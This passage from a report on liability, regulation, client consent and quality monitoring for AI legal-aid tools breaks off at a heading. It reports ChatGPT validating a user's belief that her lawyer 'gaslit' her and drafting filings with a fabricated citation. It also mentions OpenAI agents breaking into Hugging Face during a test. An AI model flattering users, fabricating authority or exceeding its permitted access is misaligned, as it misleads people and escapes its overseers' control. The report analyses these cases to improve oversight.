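The order does not require DoNotPay's answers to be right. The company can keep selling the service if it describes the service truthfully, and a builder that promises very little faces little risk under a law against false promises. Customers also can't sue under the FTC Act themselves. Many state consumer laws allow private claims, but some protect only people who buy for personal or household use, which would exclude a legal-aid organisation.

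### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

Rules against unauthorised legal practice offer a fourth route. They apply most strongly to tools that serve the public directly, as the Ohio company's pleading service for homeowners did. They are even narrower in England and Wales, where anyone may give general legal advice and only certain activities, such as conducting litigation, require authorisation.

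Nippon Life Insurance Company of America is trying this route against OpenAI in federal court in Chicago. It had stopped paying disability benefits to Graciela Dela Torre, who sued. She settled in January 2024, giving up all further claims over the policy in return for a payment. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her the settlement prevented it.

Nippon Life alleges that Dela Torre then uploaded the lawyer's correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, according to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026). ChatGPT agreed that he had. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to prepare more than 60 filings across two lawsuits, including one with a fabricated citation.

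In the complaint that it filed on 4 March 2026, Nippon Life (2026) makes three claims:

| Claim | What Nippon Life says OpenAI did | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with a contract | Induced Dela Torre to break the settlement | OpenAI must have known of the settlement and meant her to break it |
| Abuse of process | Helped her file motions meant to harass the insurer | She chose what to file and why |
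| Unlicensed practice of law | Gave advice and drafted court papers without a licence | Illinois wrote the statute for people |

The plaintiff wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. The order could matter most to other builders, because it might force OpenAI to stop offering legal drafting to anyone in the state.

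OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss the case. According to RTÉ, it argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill. It also argued that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judge in her own cases should be the one to deal with improper filings. The motion was still pending on 9 October 2026.

Nippon Life replied that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, so OpenAI's own conduct and knowledge matter. That is a good answer to the argument that software can't intend anything, but it means Nippon Life now has to show that OpenAI knew about one user's settlement. Nippon Life relies partly on OpenAI's monitoring of conversations, but a message can pass through an automated monitoring system without anyone at OpenAI learning what it means.

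Nippon Life also cites OpenAI's account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI described those agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal, and the insurer argues that this contradicts OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a program that predicts words. The contrast is embarrassing for OpenAI but proves little here, because an agent's persistence in a hacking test doesn't show that OpenAI wanted Dela Torre to break a contract.

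The licensing claim depends less on intent, and Kalish thinks it would be clear-cut if a friend without a licence had given Dela Torre the same help. But he points out that Nippon Life relied on Illinois's general licensing statute, which dates from the 1800s, rather than a 1917 law that specifically bars corporations from practising law. If the judge rejects the claim because the older statute covers only people, another plaintiff could sue under the 1917 law.

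Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* treats the dispute as a product-liability case about a tool built without a firm boundary between legal information and legal practice. That describes the fault better than calling it a hallucination, since most of the alleged harm came from encouragement and volume. But Nippon Life's losses are mainly legal fees, so calling ChatGPT a defective product would again raise the problem of recovering financial losses. Nippon Life is also the opponent of the person who received the advice, so even if it wins, a user who lost a good claim because of a chatbot would need a different theory.

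### Which tools the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act of 2024 gives builders duties that apply before anything goes wrong. The heaviest apply to systems it classes as high-risk, and that classification depends mainly on who uses the tool and for what purpose.

| Tool | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agency tool that assesses eligibility for essential benefits, or helps to cut or reclaim them | Yes | The Act lists this use by or for public authorities |
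| Tool that helps a judge research the law and apply it to the facts | Yes | The Act lists this use by or for judicial authorities |
| Tool that helps an authority examine asylum applications | Yes | The Act lists this use |
| Tool that only removes names from judgments | No | It is a purely administrative aid |
| Legal-aid organisation's tool for drafting a client's appeal | Normally no | The organisation acts for the claimant, not the authority or court |
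| Tool that decides who receives publicly funded legal aid | Unclear | Legal aid may or may not count as an essential public benefit |

A European version of Nevada's appeals tool would almost certainly be high-risk, but the tool that drafted the worker's appeal would not. This makes some sense, because only the agency's output can take away a benefit. It is unclear how the Act classifies intake tools, which deserve more attention from legal-aid organisations because they can also deny someone help. An organisation that screens applicants on behalf of a public legal-aid authority should get advice before assuming that the Act treats its tool like an ordinary drafting aid.

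An exception also covers tools on the list that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and don't significantly influence the decision. The builder assesses whether its own tool qualifies, and must record that assessment and register the system. A tool that profiles people never qualifies. It would be a poor reading of the exception to call a recommended ruling preparatory when the official usually signs it.

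For high-risk systems, the Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the builder and the body that uses the system. The builder must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. The body that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need. An agency that gives a referee five minutes for a complex file could therefore be at fault even if the builder's design was sound.

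These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the table, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. Once the duties apply, builders and users that break them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is lower for small companies.

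A fine does not compensate the claimant. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove but abandoned it in 2025, so a worker who loses only money must still rely on national law.

### Michigan's fraud system

A similar system had already gone wrong at Michigan's unemployment agency. In October 2013, the agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), built by Fast Enterprises. MiDAS used programmed rules, not a language model, to compare what claimants had reported with employers' records, and it treated many differences as signs of fraud.

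One rule spread a person's earnings evenly over a whole quarter. For example, if someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost the job, the software could show earnings of about $460 in every week, which would make an honest claim for the seventh week look false.

MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account that former claimants no longer checked, and allowed ten days to reply. If no reply arrived, it could issue a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The agency demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest. It collected the money by taking tax refunds and part of people's wages. People could appeal, but some first learned of the accusation when the money disappeared.

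The agency stopped issuing fully automated findings in August 2015. It then rechecked 22,427 of them and found 20,965 wrong, an error rate of 93%. A wider review, which it completed in 2017, covered fraud findings from the whole period:

| How the agency made the finding | Cases | Share wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer only | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

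The second row shows a much lower error rate where an employee had been involved, but nearly half of those findings were still wrong. That should worry any agency that relies on a human reviewer. The difference between the rows doesn't measure the effect of review, because employees may have handled different kinds of cases, and "some human involvement" could mean very little. An employee who saw the averaged earnings but not the weekly pay records would have had good reason to agree with the computer.

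Claimants sued the state in 2015. The state fought the case for seven years, first over whether they had sued in time and then over whether they could claim damages. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency that people could seek damages from the state for violating their due process rights under the state constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October. It had already refunded about $21 million it had wrongly collected.

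In a separate federal case, Cahoo v. SAS, claimants sued Fast Enterprises, the fraud-detection software supplier SAS, and CSG, which helped manage the project. Constitutional rights bind governments, so the claimants had to argue that these private contractors had acted as part of the state. They also had to connect each company's work to what had happened to them. An appeals court let claims against agency officials go ahead in 2019 but ruled against the claimants in 2023, leaving them without a judgment against any of the contractors.

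The state's larger share was partly fair, because the agency decided to act on the findings without checking them. But when a contractor builds what an agency specifies, the contractor can blame the specification and the agency's staff can blame the software. A contract that states who must test each rule, and who pays if it is wrong, would prevent much of this dispute. Public agencies can demand such terms far more easily than the people they accuse can.

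### Garfield, where the builder is the law firm

Garfield, an English firm that recovers small debts, avoids this split because the company that runs the AI system is also the regulated law firm. Its founders are Philip Young, a former associate at the law firm Baker McKenzie, and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist. The SRA announced Garfield's authorisation in May 2025, although NDTV's *AI-Powered Law Firm Wins Court Case Against Human Attorneys* gives the date as April.

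Before authorising Garfield, the SRA looked at how the firm would check the quality of its work, protect confidential information, avoid conflicts of interest and manage hallucinations. Garfield's system must get the client's approval before each step, and it may not suggest case law. The ban on suggesting case law removes the most common source of fabricated citations. Named solicitors remain responsible for everything the system produces.

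The client's approval is a limited safeguard. A freelancer can confirm the date and amount of her unpaid invoice, but she probably can't tell whether a legal argument is sound, so the solicitors' review matters more. At the launch, Young said he was checking every output and expected to move to samples later. Sampling suits debt claims better than benefits appeals, because the documents in debt claims are more alike and an error in one is more likely to appear in the others.

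In May 2026 Garfield won a three-hour trial at Wandsworth County Court for Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance consultant whose client had not paid her. The court awarded her £7,000 and rejected the other side's counterclaim. She paid about £400 in fees. Garfield's system prepared the documents, including four witness statements, and the firm hired a human barrister to argue the case. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) and NDTV report that the other side also had a barrister.

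Young called this the first trial that an "AI lawyer" had won against human opposition. The description leaves out the barrister, and one win can't show how often the system makes mistakes. By then the firm had processed more than 600 claims and recovered about £500,000, according to Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026). That averages roughly £830 per claim, but the average doesn't show how many claims failed or how many drafts needed correction.

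Accountability is the clearer advantage. If Garfield files a claim after the legal time limit, the client can pursue the firm, and the SRA can discipline both the firm and its solicitors. An incorporated law firm in England must also carry at least £3 million of insurance for each claim. Garfield may still argue with a model supplier about who caused an error, but the client doesn't have to wait for them to settle it.

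A legal-aid organisation that buys its software can copy only part of this arrangement. It can insure itself and take responsibility towards its clients, but it can't inspect or repair the vendor's system as Garfield can its own. When it finds that the tool has been dropping photographs, it depends on the vendor to fix the fault and identify the other clients whose files are incomplete. The contract should require the vendor to do both within a fixed time, because some of those clients may have only ten days to appeal.

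## What the client decides and what falls on the client

If a tool leaves out the warehouse worker's doctor's note, she loses the benefit, although she chose neither the tool nor the vendor. She decides the aims of her case, can refuse to let anyone put confidential information into a tool, and is responsible for the truth of the facts she gives. She has much less control over what happens after someone else makes a mistake.

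### Aims and facts

Under Model Rule 1.2, which most US states follow in some form, the client decides the objectives of her case, including whether to settle. Her lawyer has to consult her about how to pursue them, but she can't veto every working method. For example, the lawyer can ask an AI model a general question about good cause without her permission if the question reveals nothing about her.

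A draft can change the aim of a case without anyone noticing. Suppose the worker hopes her employer will take her back, and the model drafts an argument that her supervisor forced her out. The argument might win the benefit but end any chance of returning to the job. If the paralegal wrote down the worker's aims at intake, in the worker's own words, the reviewer can compare the draft with them.

The worker can't choose the facts, but she may be the only person who knows whether the draft has them right. For example, the draft might say that she showed her doctor's note to her supervisor before she left. If that is false, a careful reviewer could still miss the error, because the claim helps her case and nothing in the file contradicts it. If she then repeats it at the hearing, she may face an accusation of fraud. Since 2013, US federal law has required states to add a penalty of at least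 15% when they recover unemployment benefits obtained by fraud. In England and Wales, a party who signs a statement of truth without honestly believing it can face contempt proceedings.

The paralegal should therefore read the facts to her one at a time before filing and ask how she knows each one.

### When the organisation needs her consent

The ABA's Opinion 512 requires a lawyer to get a client's informed consent before putting information about the client's case into a self-learning tool. Such a tool may use what people type to improve itself, so one client's information could appear in an answer to someone else. Under the opinion, a standard clause in the client agreement, such as "we may use AI," isn't enough. The lawyer has to explain why she wants to use the tool, what information would go into it, how others could use that information against the client, and how the tool would help.

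States can set a different threshold for consent than the ABA does. The Florida Bar's Opinion 24-1, quoted in Katten's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice*, recommends getting consent before using any third-party generative AI program that would involve disclosing confidential information. That could cover a vendor that never trains on its customers' documents, while the ABA's rule might not.

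The terms required by a recent court order are a reasonable minimum for the vendor's contract. In the employment case *Archie Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, Dominguez Braswell (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, restricted how the parties could use confidential documents. According to Mondaq's *Are Your Conversations With AI Shielded From Discovery*, they may upload the documents to an AI tool only if the provider's contract bars it from training on them and from disclosing them to others unless disclosure is essential. The judge warned the plaintiff that this rules out standard ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

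Consent also has to come before the worker shares sensitive information. If an automated agent answers the organisation's phone, she may describe her medical condition before any person has mentioned AI. The recording should explain at the start that AI is answering, and let her reach a person or leave a number instead.

### A notice for the worker

This notice assumes that the vendor's contract meets the Colorado standard. The organisation would fill in the brackets.

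> We would like to use an AI program called [name] to help write the argument for your hearing. It can save us time, but it makes mistakes. It may leave out a fact or get the law wrong. [Lawyer's name] will check the argument against your papers before we send it.
>
> The program would read your refusal letter, your text messages with your supervisor and your doctor's note. These would go to a company called [vendor]. The company has promised not to train AI on them, to share them only with [names], and to delete them after [number] days. If it broke that promise, or if someone hacked it, other people could learn about your health or use your messages against you.
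>
> You can say no. We will still take your case, and we will write the argument ourselves. You can also keep the doctor's note out of the program. If you change your mind later, tell us, but we may not be able to take back what we have already sent.
>
> Please do not paste our letters or emails into ChatGPT or any other chatbot. The other side might then be able to ask for them.
>
> My answer: Yes / Yes, but not my doctor's note / No

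Because a signature doesn't show that the worker understood the notice, the paralegal should go through it with her, with an interpreter if she needs one, and ask her to say in her own words what would go to the company. A new vendor or a new use of her documents would need a new conversation.

### If she refuses

If a client refuses the use of AI, the organisation should write her argument by hand and keep her place in the queue. It also has to record her refusal where everyone who opens the file will see it, because email, video calls and document software now include AI features. A volunteer who turns on automatic meeting notes could send her medical history to a company she has never heard of.

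If the client withholds only the doctor's note, the model can still draft from the other documents. The paralegal then has to add the medical argument herself, and the reviewer should expect the draft to read as though the note did not exist.

An organisation that can't do the work without the tool should say so before it accepts the case. If it has already accepted the case, it should first file the short notice of appeal by hand to meet the ten-day deadline, then help the client find someone else to take the case.

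### Whether consent means much when help is free

The worker has ten days, no money for a lawyer and, if this organisation turns her away, probably nowhere else to go. Many people in her position would sign any consent form they were given. She may not believe the statement that she can refuse, and she has no way to judge a software company's security. Under the recitals of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, consent is not free if a person can't refuse without suffering for it, and a clear imbalance of power can invalidate it. Organisations under that law can often rely on grounds other than consent, such as the need to prepare a legal claim.

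Refusing AI may mean refusing help, because staff time is limited and time spent writing by hand for one client isn't available for another. The San Bernardino team estimates that a letter that takes two hours by hand takes about 30 minutes with a tool, so one client who refuses uses about as much staff time as four who accept.

That would be a serious burden, but at the rates the randomised trials found, writing a two-hour document without the AI tool adds at most 44 minutes. If one client in 20 refused, the extra work would average about two minutes per client. Most organisations can probably manage that, and the client's consent means much more if she has a real alternative. The reply is stronger for services that staff could not provide without the tool, such as answering calls in several languages at night.

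The worker's consent covers only the disclosure of her information, so it doesn't excuse careless checking. Under Model Rule 1.8, a US lawyer generally can't have a client give up malpractice claims in advance unless a separate lawyer represents her in making that agreement. Asking the worker in a notice to "accept the risk of AI errors" would therefore probably not protect the lawyer, and it might discourage the worker from complaining.

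### When the lawyer's mistake binds the client

The leading US authority is Link v. Wabash Railroad Co. (1962). Link sued a railway after his car and a train collided. Six years into the case, his lawyer missed a conference with the judge after phoning that morning to say he was busy with papers for another court. The judge dismissed the lawsuit the same day. The US Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by four votes to three, reasoning that Link could not avoid the consequences of what his lawyer, a "freely selected agent", had done.

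That reason fits legal aid badly, since the worker took the only help she could find. The court's other reason applies to her as much as to Link. The railway had done nothing wrong, and reviving the case would have made it bear the consequences of his lawyer's failings. The majority added that a client in Link's position could sue his lawyer.

Civil courts in England and Wales also generally treat a lawyer's failure as the client's own. The House of Lords applied a similar rule to a claim against a public body in Al-Mehdawi, reported in 1990. An Iraqi student's solicitors sent the notice of his deportation hearing to the wrong address, and he lost the appeal in his absence. The Lords held that the process had not been unfair, because his own advisers were at fault. The Court of Appeal was more lenient in the asylum case FP (Iran) in 2007, holding that no general principle makes a person answer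 for a representative's procedural errors. A client is therefore better protected where a mistake could send her back to persecution than where it costs her a benefit.

### What she can do about it

| Route | What she has to show | What she can get |
|---|---|---|
| Reopening the case | A good reason for the failure, and usually that she acted quickly | A decision on her actual claim |
| Complaint to the lawyer's regulator | A breach of professional rules | Discipline of the lawyer, but usually no money |
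| Complaint to the Legal Ombudsman (England and Wales) | Poor service | An apology, a refund or compensation of up to £50,000 |
| Negligence claim | Careless work that cost her something of value | Damages |

Reopening a case is the best remedy because it can restore the benefit itself. US states differ on whether a representative's mistake excuses a late unemployment appeal. In federal civil cases, Rule 60(b) allows a court to set aside a judgment for "excusable neglect" within a year. The judge considers the harm to the other side, the length of the delay, the reason for it and whether the party acted in good faith. A lawyer's carelessness can qualify, but it often doesn't. Under Denton v TH White (2014), English civil courts consider how serious the failure was, why it happened and what is fair in all the circumstances.

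A negligence claim is much harder to prove. In most US states the worker would have to win a case within a case, showing first that no reasonably careful lawyer would have left out the doctor's note, and then that she would probably have won her benefit with the note included. She might need evidence from the doctor, proof that her employer knew about her condition, and an expert to testify about what a competent lawyer would have done.

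English courts can instead compensate a client for the chance she lost, provided it was a real one. Suppose the benefit was worth $6,000 in a US case and £6,000 in an English one. If her appeal had a 40% chance of success, most US courts would award nothing, while an English court could award £2,400. If it had a 70% chance, she could recover the full $6,000 in the United States but £4,200 in England.

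The worker must also have been honest. In Perry v Raleys (2019), a retired miner said his solicitors' bad advice had cost him part of a compensation payment. The UK Supreme Court held that he had to prove he would have made an honest claim for it, and he lost because the trial judge had found that he would not. If the worker leaves a false statement in a draft, that statement could later defeat her claim against the lawyer who filed the draft.

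Few lawyers would take such a case for $6,000, since a one-third contingency fee would bring them only $2,000. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 also protects many unpaid volunteers from ordinary negligence claims, though not the organisations they work for. Link's suggestion that a client can sue her lawyer is therefore realistic for a serious injury but mostly impractical for a lost benefit.

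### Using a chatbot without a lawyer

Someone who files a chatbot's work herself has no lawyer to complain about if it is wrong. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to people who represent themselves as well as to lawyers, and state courts also penalise self-represented people. In Kruse v. Karlen (2024), a Missouri appeals court found that only two of the 24 cases cited in a self-represented man's brief were genuine. He said he had paid an online consultant he believed was a lawyer. The court dismissed his appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000 towards the other side's legal fees.

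The UK Supreme Court took a similar view of procedural rules in Barton v Wright Hassall (2018). Barton, who had no lawyer, was suing his former solicitors for negligence and served the claim by email just before the deadline. The rules didn't allow email unless the other side had agreed to it, so the court ruled against him by three votes to two, and he lost the claim. Someone could lose a claim the same way if a chatbot told her to email it.

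There is little evidence on how often people check a chatbot's advice. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines 153 accounts that people posted on Reddit of using AI for real legal problems, along with 5,341 reactions from other users. Some people had compared several models or asked other users to evaluate the advice, but most accounts mentioned no checking. Owens and colleagues conclude that these people acted because the advice sounded like a lawyer's and reassured them. The accounts don't support so strong a conclusion, since someone can check a statute without mentioning it in a post. People who write about their cases on Reddit may also differ from those who don't.

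### Whether the other side can read the chats

US law protects a party's legal preparations in two main ways. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and her lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The work product doctrine covers material that someone prepares for a lawsuit. Judges have disagreed about how each applies to chatbots:

| Case, all 2026 | Who used the chatbot | Had a lawyer? | Protected? |
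|---|---|---|---|
| United States v. Heppner (federal, New York) | A criminal defendant | Yes | No |
| Shealy v. Seaside (Massachusetts) | A party's romantic partner, on his behalf | Yes | No |
| Warner v. Gilbarco (federal, Michigan) | A plaintiff | No | Yes |
| Morgan v. V2X (federal, Colorado) | A plaintiff | No | Yes, apart from the tool's name |
| Assini v. Hayward (New York) | A defendant | No | Yes |

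Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, used Claude to work out possible defences after learning he was under investigation. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording the chats. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that the documents were not privileged, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' chats and disclose them to third parties. The documents were not work product either, because Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to make them. Sending them to his lawyers afterwards did not change this.

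Dominguez Braswell distinguished Heppner's case partly because it was criminal. The federal rule for civil cases protects material that a party prepares, with or without a lawyer's involvement. She also pointed out that a person without a lawyer is both party and advocate. In her view, a company's access to the chats doesn't end all privacy, because otherwise nobody with a Gmail account would have any. The Michigan judge in Warner reasoned that AI programs "are tools, not persons", as Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* reports.

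Some of the disagreement comes from the difference between attorney-client privilege and work product protection. A client can lose privilege by sharing a communication with almost any outsider, but she normally loses work product protection only by giving the material to her opponent or making it much easier for the opponent to get. Storing a draft with OpenAI does neither, so a chat can lose privilege and still be protected as work product.

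In *Assini v Hayward*, a New York case, Fischer (2026) followed the Colorado ruling and blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for a self-represented defendant's prompts, uploads and answers. She also warned him that his use of AI was hindering the case and that breaking the court's AI rules could lead to sanctions. A day earlier, the Texas Business Court had protected another litigant's ChatGPT conversations, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

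In all five cases in the table, the people without lawyers kept their chats private and the people with lawyers did not. Heppner was a criminal case but Shealy was a civil one, so criminal proceedings alone can't explain the difference. According to National Law Review's *Powerful Tool, but Not an Attorney*, the Massachusetts judge declined to follow the Colorado and Michigan rulings because Shealy had a lawyer and had not consulted him about using ChatGPT. The questions the worker asks a chatbot on her own may therefore have less protection once a legal-aid organisation takes her case.

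A client may also lose privilege in her lawyer's letters by putting them into an AI tool. Judge Rakoff held that Heppner gave up any privilege in his lawyers' advice by typing it into Claude. He suggested that the result might have been different if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, but he did not decide the point. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and argue that on its logic a defendant who used an AI translator would lose privilege. A Spanish-speaking client could easily use one on a letter she can't read, so the organisation should send her a translation.

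Deleting chats with an AI tool is risky for the client. Once a person has a legal duty to preserve evidence, that duty covers relevant prompts and answers, according to Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026).

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

An organisation that publishes a chatbot may have to answer for what it tells people. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking a flight after his grandmother's death. The chatbot suggested he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but the airline did not allow this and refused him the refund. Rivers (2024) decided the dispute, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

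Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, roughly the difference between the two fares, according to Mondaq's *Airline Ordered to Compensate a BC Man*. The correct rule was on another page of the website, but the tribunal did not expect a customer to check one part of the site against another, according to Business Law Today.

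The decision does not bind courts in the United States or England, and McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the decision does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI. That matters little to the reasoning, which treats a chatbot's answer like any other statement on the company's website. The organisations behind LIA and Bailey B. would probably struggle to argue that only the software was responsible for a wrong answer.

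A tenant who relied on such an answer would still have a harder case than Moffatt. The airline owed him a duty of care because of their commercial relationship, but the tenant paid nothing and may have seen a disclaimer. Moffatt could also prove his loss by comparing two fares, while a tenant given the wrong deadline would have to show that she could have kept her home by responding in time.

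## Monitoring the tool and responding to errors

Clients rarely report a tool's errors, because most of them never see its output. *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report* (Hagan and Al Haider, 2026) describes a prototype that helps lawyers in Oklahoma work out which parts of a criminal record a person can clear. If it gets a client's eligibility wrong, the client may find out months later, when a court rejects the petition and it is too late to fix the mistake. By then the rejection is hard to trace to the tool. An organisation therefore has to look for errors itself, before launch and for as long as it uses the tool.

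### Past cases with agreed answers

The Oklahoma prototype came from a class at Stanford's Legal Design Lab, where five student teams worked with legal-aid organisations in the first half of 2026. Each team had to assess whether its tool was accurate, whether the intended users could manage it, whether a person controlled every decision that could harm someone, and whether the organisation could adopt and maintain the tool. The teams had working prototypes within weeks and spent most of their remaining time on testing, but none of the tools was ready for the public by the summer.

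Testing a tool requires cases with known answers, but lawyers may disagree about the answers. One team that built a tool to check eviction notices for legal defects asked two experienced reviewers to label the same invented notices. The reviewers disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the tool. If the team had used one reviewer's labels as the answer key, it would have counted many differences of opinion as errors by the tool.

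For unemployment appeals, the answer key for each past case could list the deadline, the good-cause rule in force at the time, and the facts the argument had to mention. Two lawyers should write their lists separately, and a third should resolve any differences. The tribunal's decision is a poor substitute for this key because the outcome doesn't always reflect the quality of the argument.

The partner organisations had no written standards to give the students, so the students had to learn them from lawyers case by case. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks* offers a starting point, with 22 criteria for judging answers to people's requests for legal help. But an average across many criteria can hide a serious error. The team that built a telephone intake tool decided that the tool should fail if it wrongly turned away an eligible caller, even if the call was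 pleasant. An appeals tool should also fail if it gives a deadline later than the real one, even if it gets full marks for its writing.

### Difficult cases and other languages

The test set should include messy files, rare situations and attempts to make the tool fail. For a claim like the worker's, it could include an unreadable photograph of a doctor's note, a refusal letter with a missing page, or a text message that hurts the client's case.

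Some test questions should also be as vague as real ones. Jones (2026) reports in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* that 70% of more than 3,800 queries to a legal tool built on GPT-4 contained no facts about the person's situation. A tool that passes a test written by lawyers, who supply the relevant facts out of habit, may do much worse on such queries. It should usually respond to them by asking for the missing facts.

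Long interviews can also cause errors. The students who worked on letters for disabled tenants found that their chatbot could lose track of something the tenant had said early in the interview, such as a request to keep a support animal. It then wrote a fluent letter that left the request out. The team's solution was to save each important fact as the tenant gave it and to draft from the saved facts instead of the conversation.

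The intake team tested its tool first on simulated callers and then on volunteers playing those callers. The partner's own paralegals then tried it and were the first to discover that the Spanish version broke down and that the tool rejected some people too early. The team concluded that it should have brought in a real tester by the third week. An organisation that serves clients in several languages should run the same cases in each, with testers who speak the language as its clients do, since a translated script won't include the phrases that confuse the tool.

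Specialists are also poor judges of whether a tool is easy to use. Lawyers who regularly clear criminal records had no trouble with the Oklahoma prototype, but lawyers from other fields got stuck immediately. A legal-aid organisation that relies on volunteers should include some of them when it tests a tool.

### A comparison group

To find out whether the tool saves time, the organisation needs some staff to work without it for a while. Otherwise it may credit the tool with the effects of other changes in the office, as a before-and-after study in Colorado would have done. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* suggests a waiting list, in which everyone gets the tool but some start later. It also suggests giving the tool to whole teams at a time, so that colleagues don't share access, and testing a fixed version while development continues separately. A small office with only one team could alternate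 weeks with and without the tool, as the Colorado adjudicators did.

The organisation should also time the work before launch instead of relying on memory. In its 2025 project, the lab estimated that a lawyer takes two to three hours to write an accommodation letter by hand, but Hagan and Al Haider estimated 30 to 60 minutes for the drafting. The two figures may cover different offices or different parts of the job. If prompting, review and correction take half an hour, the tool saves no time on a letter that takes 30 minutes to write by hand.

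A comparison group is much less useful for rare, serious errors. Suppose 5% of unaided drafts contain a serious error, and the organisation wants to show that drafts written with the tool are no more than one percentage point worse. To have an 80% chance of showing this at a one-sided 5% significance level, it would need almost 6,000 drafts in each group. Few legal-aid organisations produce that many, so most have to look for serious errors in other ways.

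### How many defective drafts leave the office

The number of defective drafts that reach a client or tribunal depends on the tool and the reviewer together:

**defective drafts that leave = drafts × share defective × (1 − share of defects caught)**

Suppose an organisation produces 2,000 drafts in a year and 8% of them, or 160, are defective. If reviewers catch 75% of the defective drafts, they stop 120 and the other 40 leave the office. The table shows the results for other defect and catch rates.

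| Illustrative: 2,000 drafts | Reviewers catch 50% | Reviewers catch 75% | Reviewers catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% defective (80 drafts) | 40 leave | 20 leave | 8 leave |
| 8% defective (160 drafts) | 80 leave | 40 leave | 16 leave |
| 12% defective (240 drafts) | 120 leave | 60 leave | 24 leave |

A better model can therefore leave clients no better off. Suppose a new version halves the share of defective drafts to 4%, but reviewers start to trust it and catch only half the defects. Out of 2,000 drafts, 40 defective ones still go out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the more capable an automated system is, the harder it becomes for a person to intervene reliably, which makes it plausible that review would weaken as the model improves.

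We can use the same arithmetic to test the eviction-notice team's claim that a 70% accurate tool with mandatory lawyer review is safer than a 95% accurate tool without it. The first tool makes 30 errors in 100 and the second makes five, so the claim holds only if the lawyer catches more than 25 of the 30, or over 83%. Reviewers can catch that share of some kinds of error. *For the record*, a review of medical documentation tools, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a fall of nearly 90%. But it also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, so a reviewer who catches 90% of the garbled words in a draft might catch far fewer of its missing facts.

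### Corrections and planted errors

An organisation can easily count how many drafts its reviewers correct, but a manager who sees only the correction rate can't tell whether a fall means that the model has improved or that reviewers are missing more defects. In the example, reviewers correct 6% of all drafts (75% of the 8% that are defective). Suppose this falls to 4%, or 80 drafts a year. If the model has improved and reviewers still catch 75% of defects, about 107 drafts are defective and 27 of them leave the office uncorrected. If the model is unchanged and reviewers now catch only half the defects, 80 defective drafts leave uncorrected.

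Measuring the size of corrections doesn't solve this, because a small correction can fix a serious error. Hospitals have used edit distance, which measures how much a person changes a draft, to assess AI replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians had to edit nearly all the drafts before sending them and that objective time savings were inconsistent. In legal work, correcting the date of a deadline changes only one or two characters, while rewriting a dull paragraph produces a large edit distance.

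An office can check whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting errors in drafts. Someone who doesn't review drafts takes a few that the office has already verified and puts one mistake in each, such as a wrong deadline or a missing doctor's note. The drafts then go into the normal queue. Staff should know that the organisation does this, but not when, and the person who plants the errors must remove every one before the drafts go to a client or tribunal.

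The results will be rough at first. If reviewers catch 15 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%. In the example, the estimate was 40 defective drafts going out, but the true number might be anywhere from 14 to 79. Planting a few errors every month and combining the results narrows the range, and it can also reveal a decline in reviewers' attention.

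Planted errors also test reviewers only on the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out. If every planted error is a fabricated case, reviewers could score 100% and still miss most omissions. The office's own mistakes are the best source of new errors to plant.

Reviewers' own assessments are not enough to show whether they are catching errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people oversaw an AI programming agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks. A lawyer who reads every draft in full could feel just as confident without ever opening the client's file.

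### Checking a random sample

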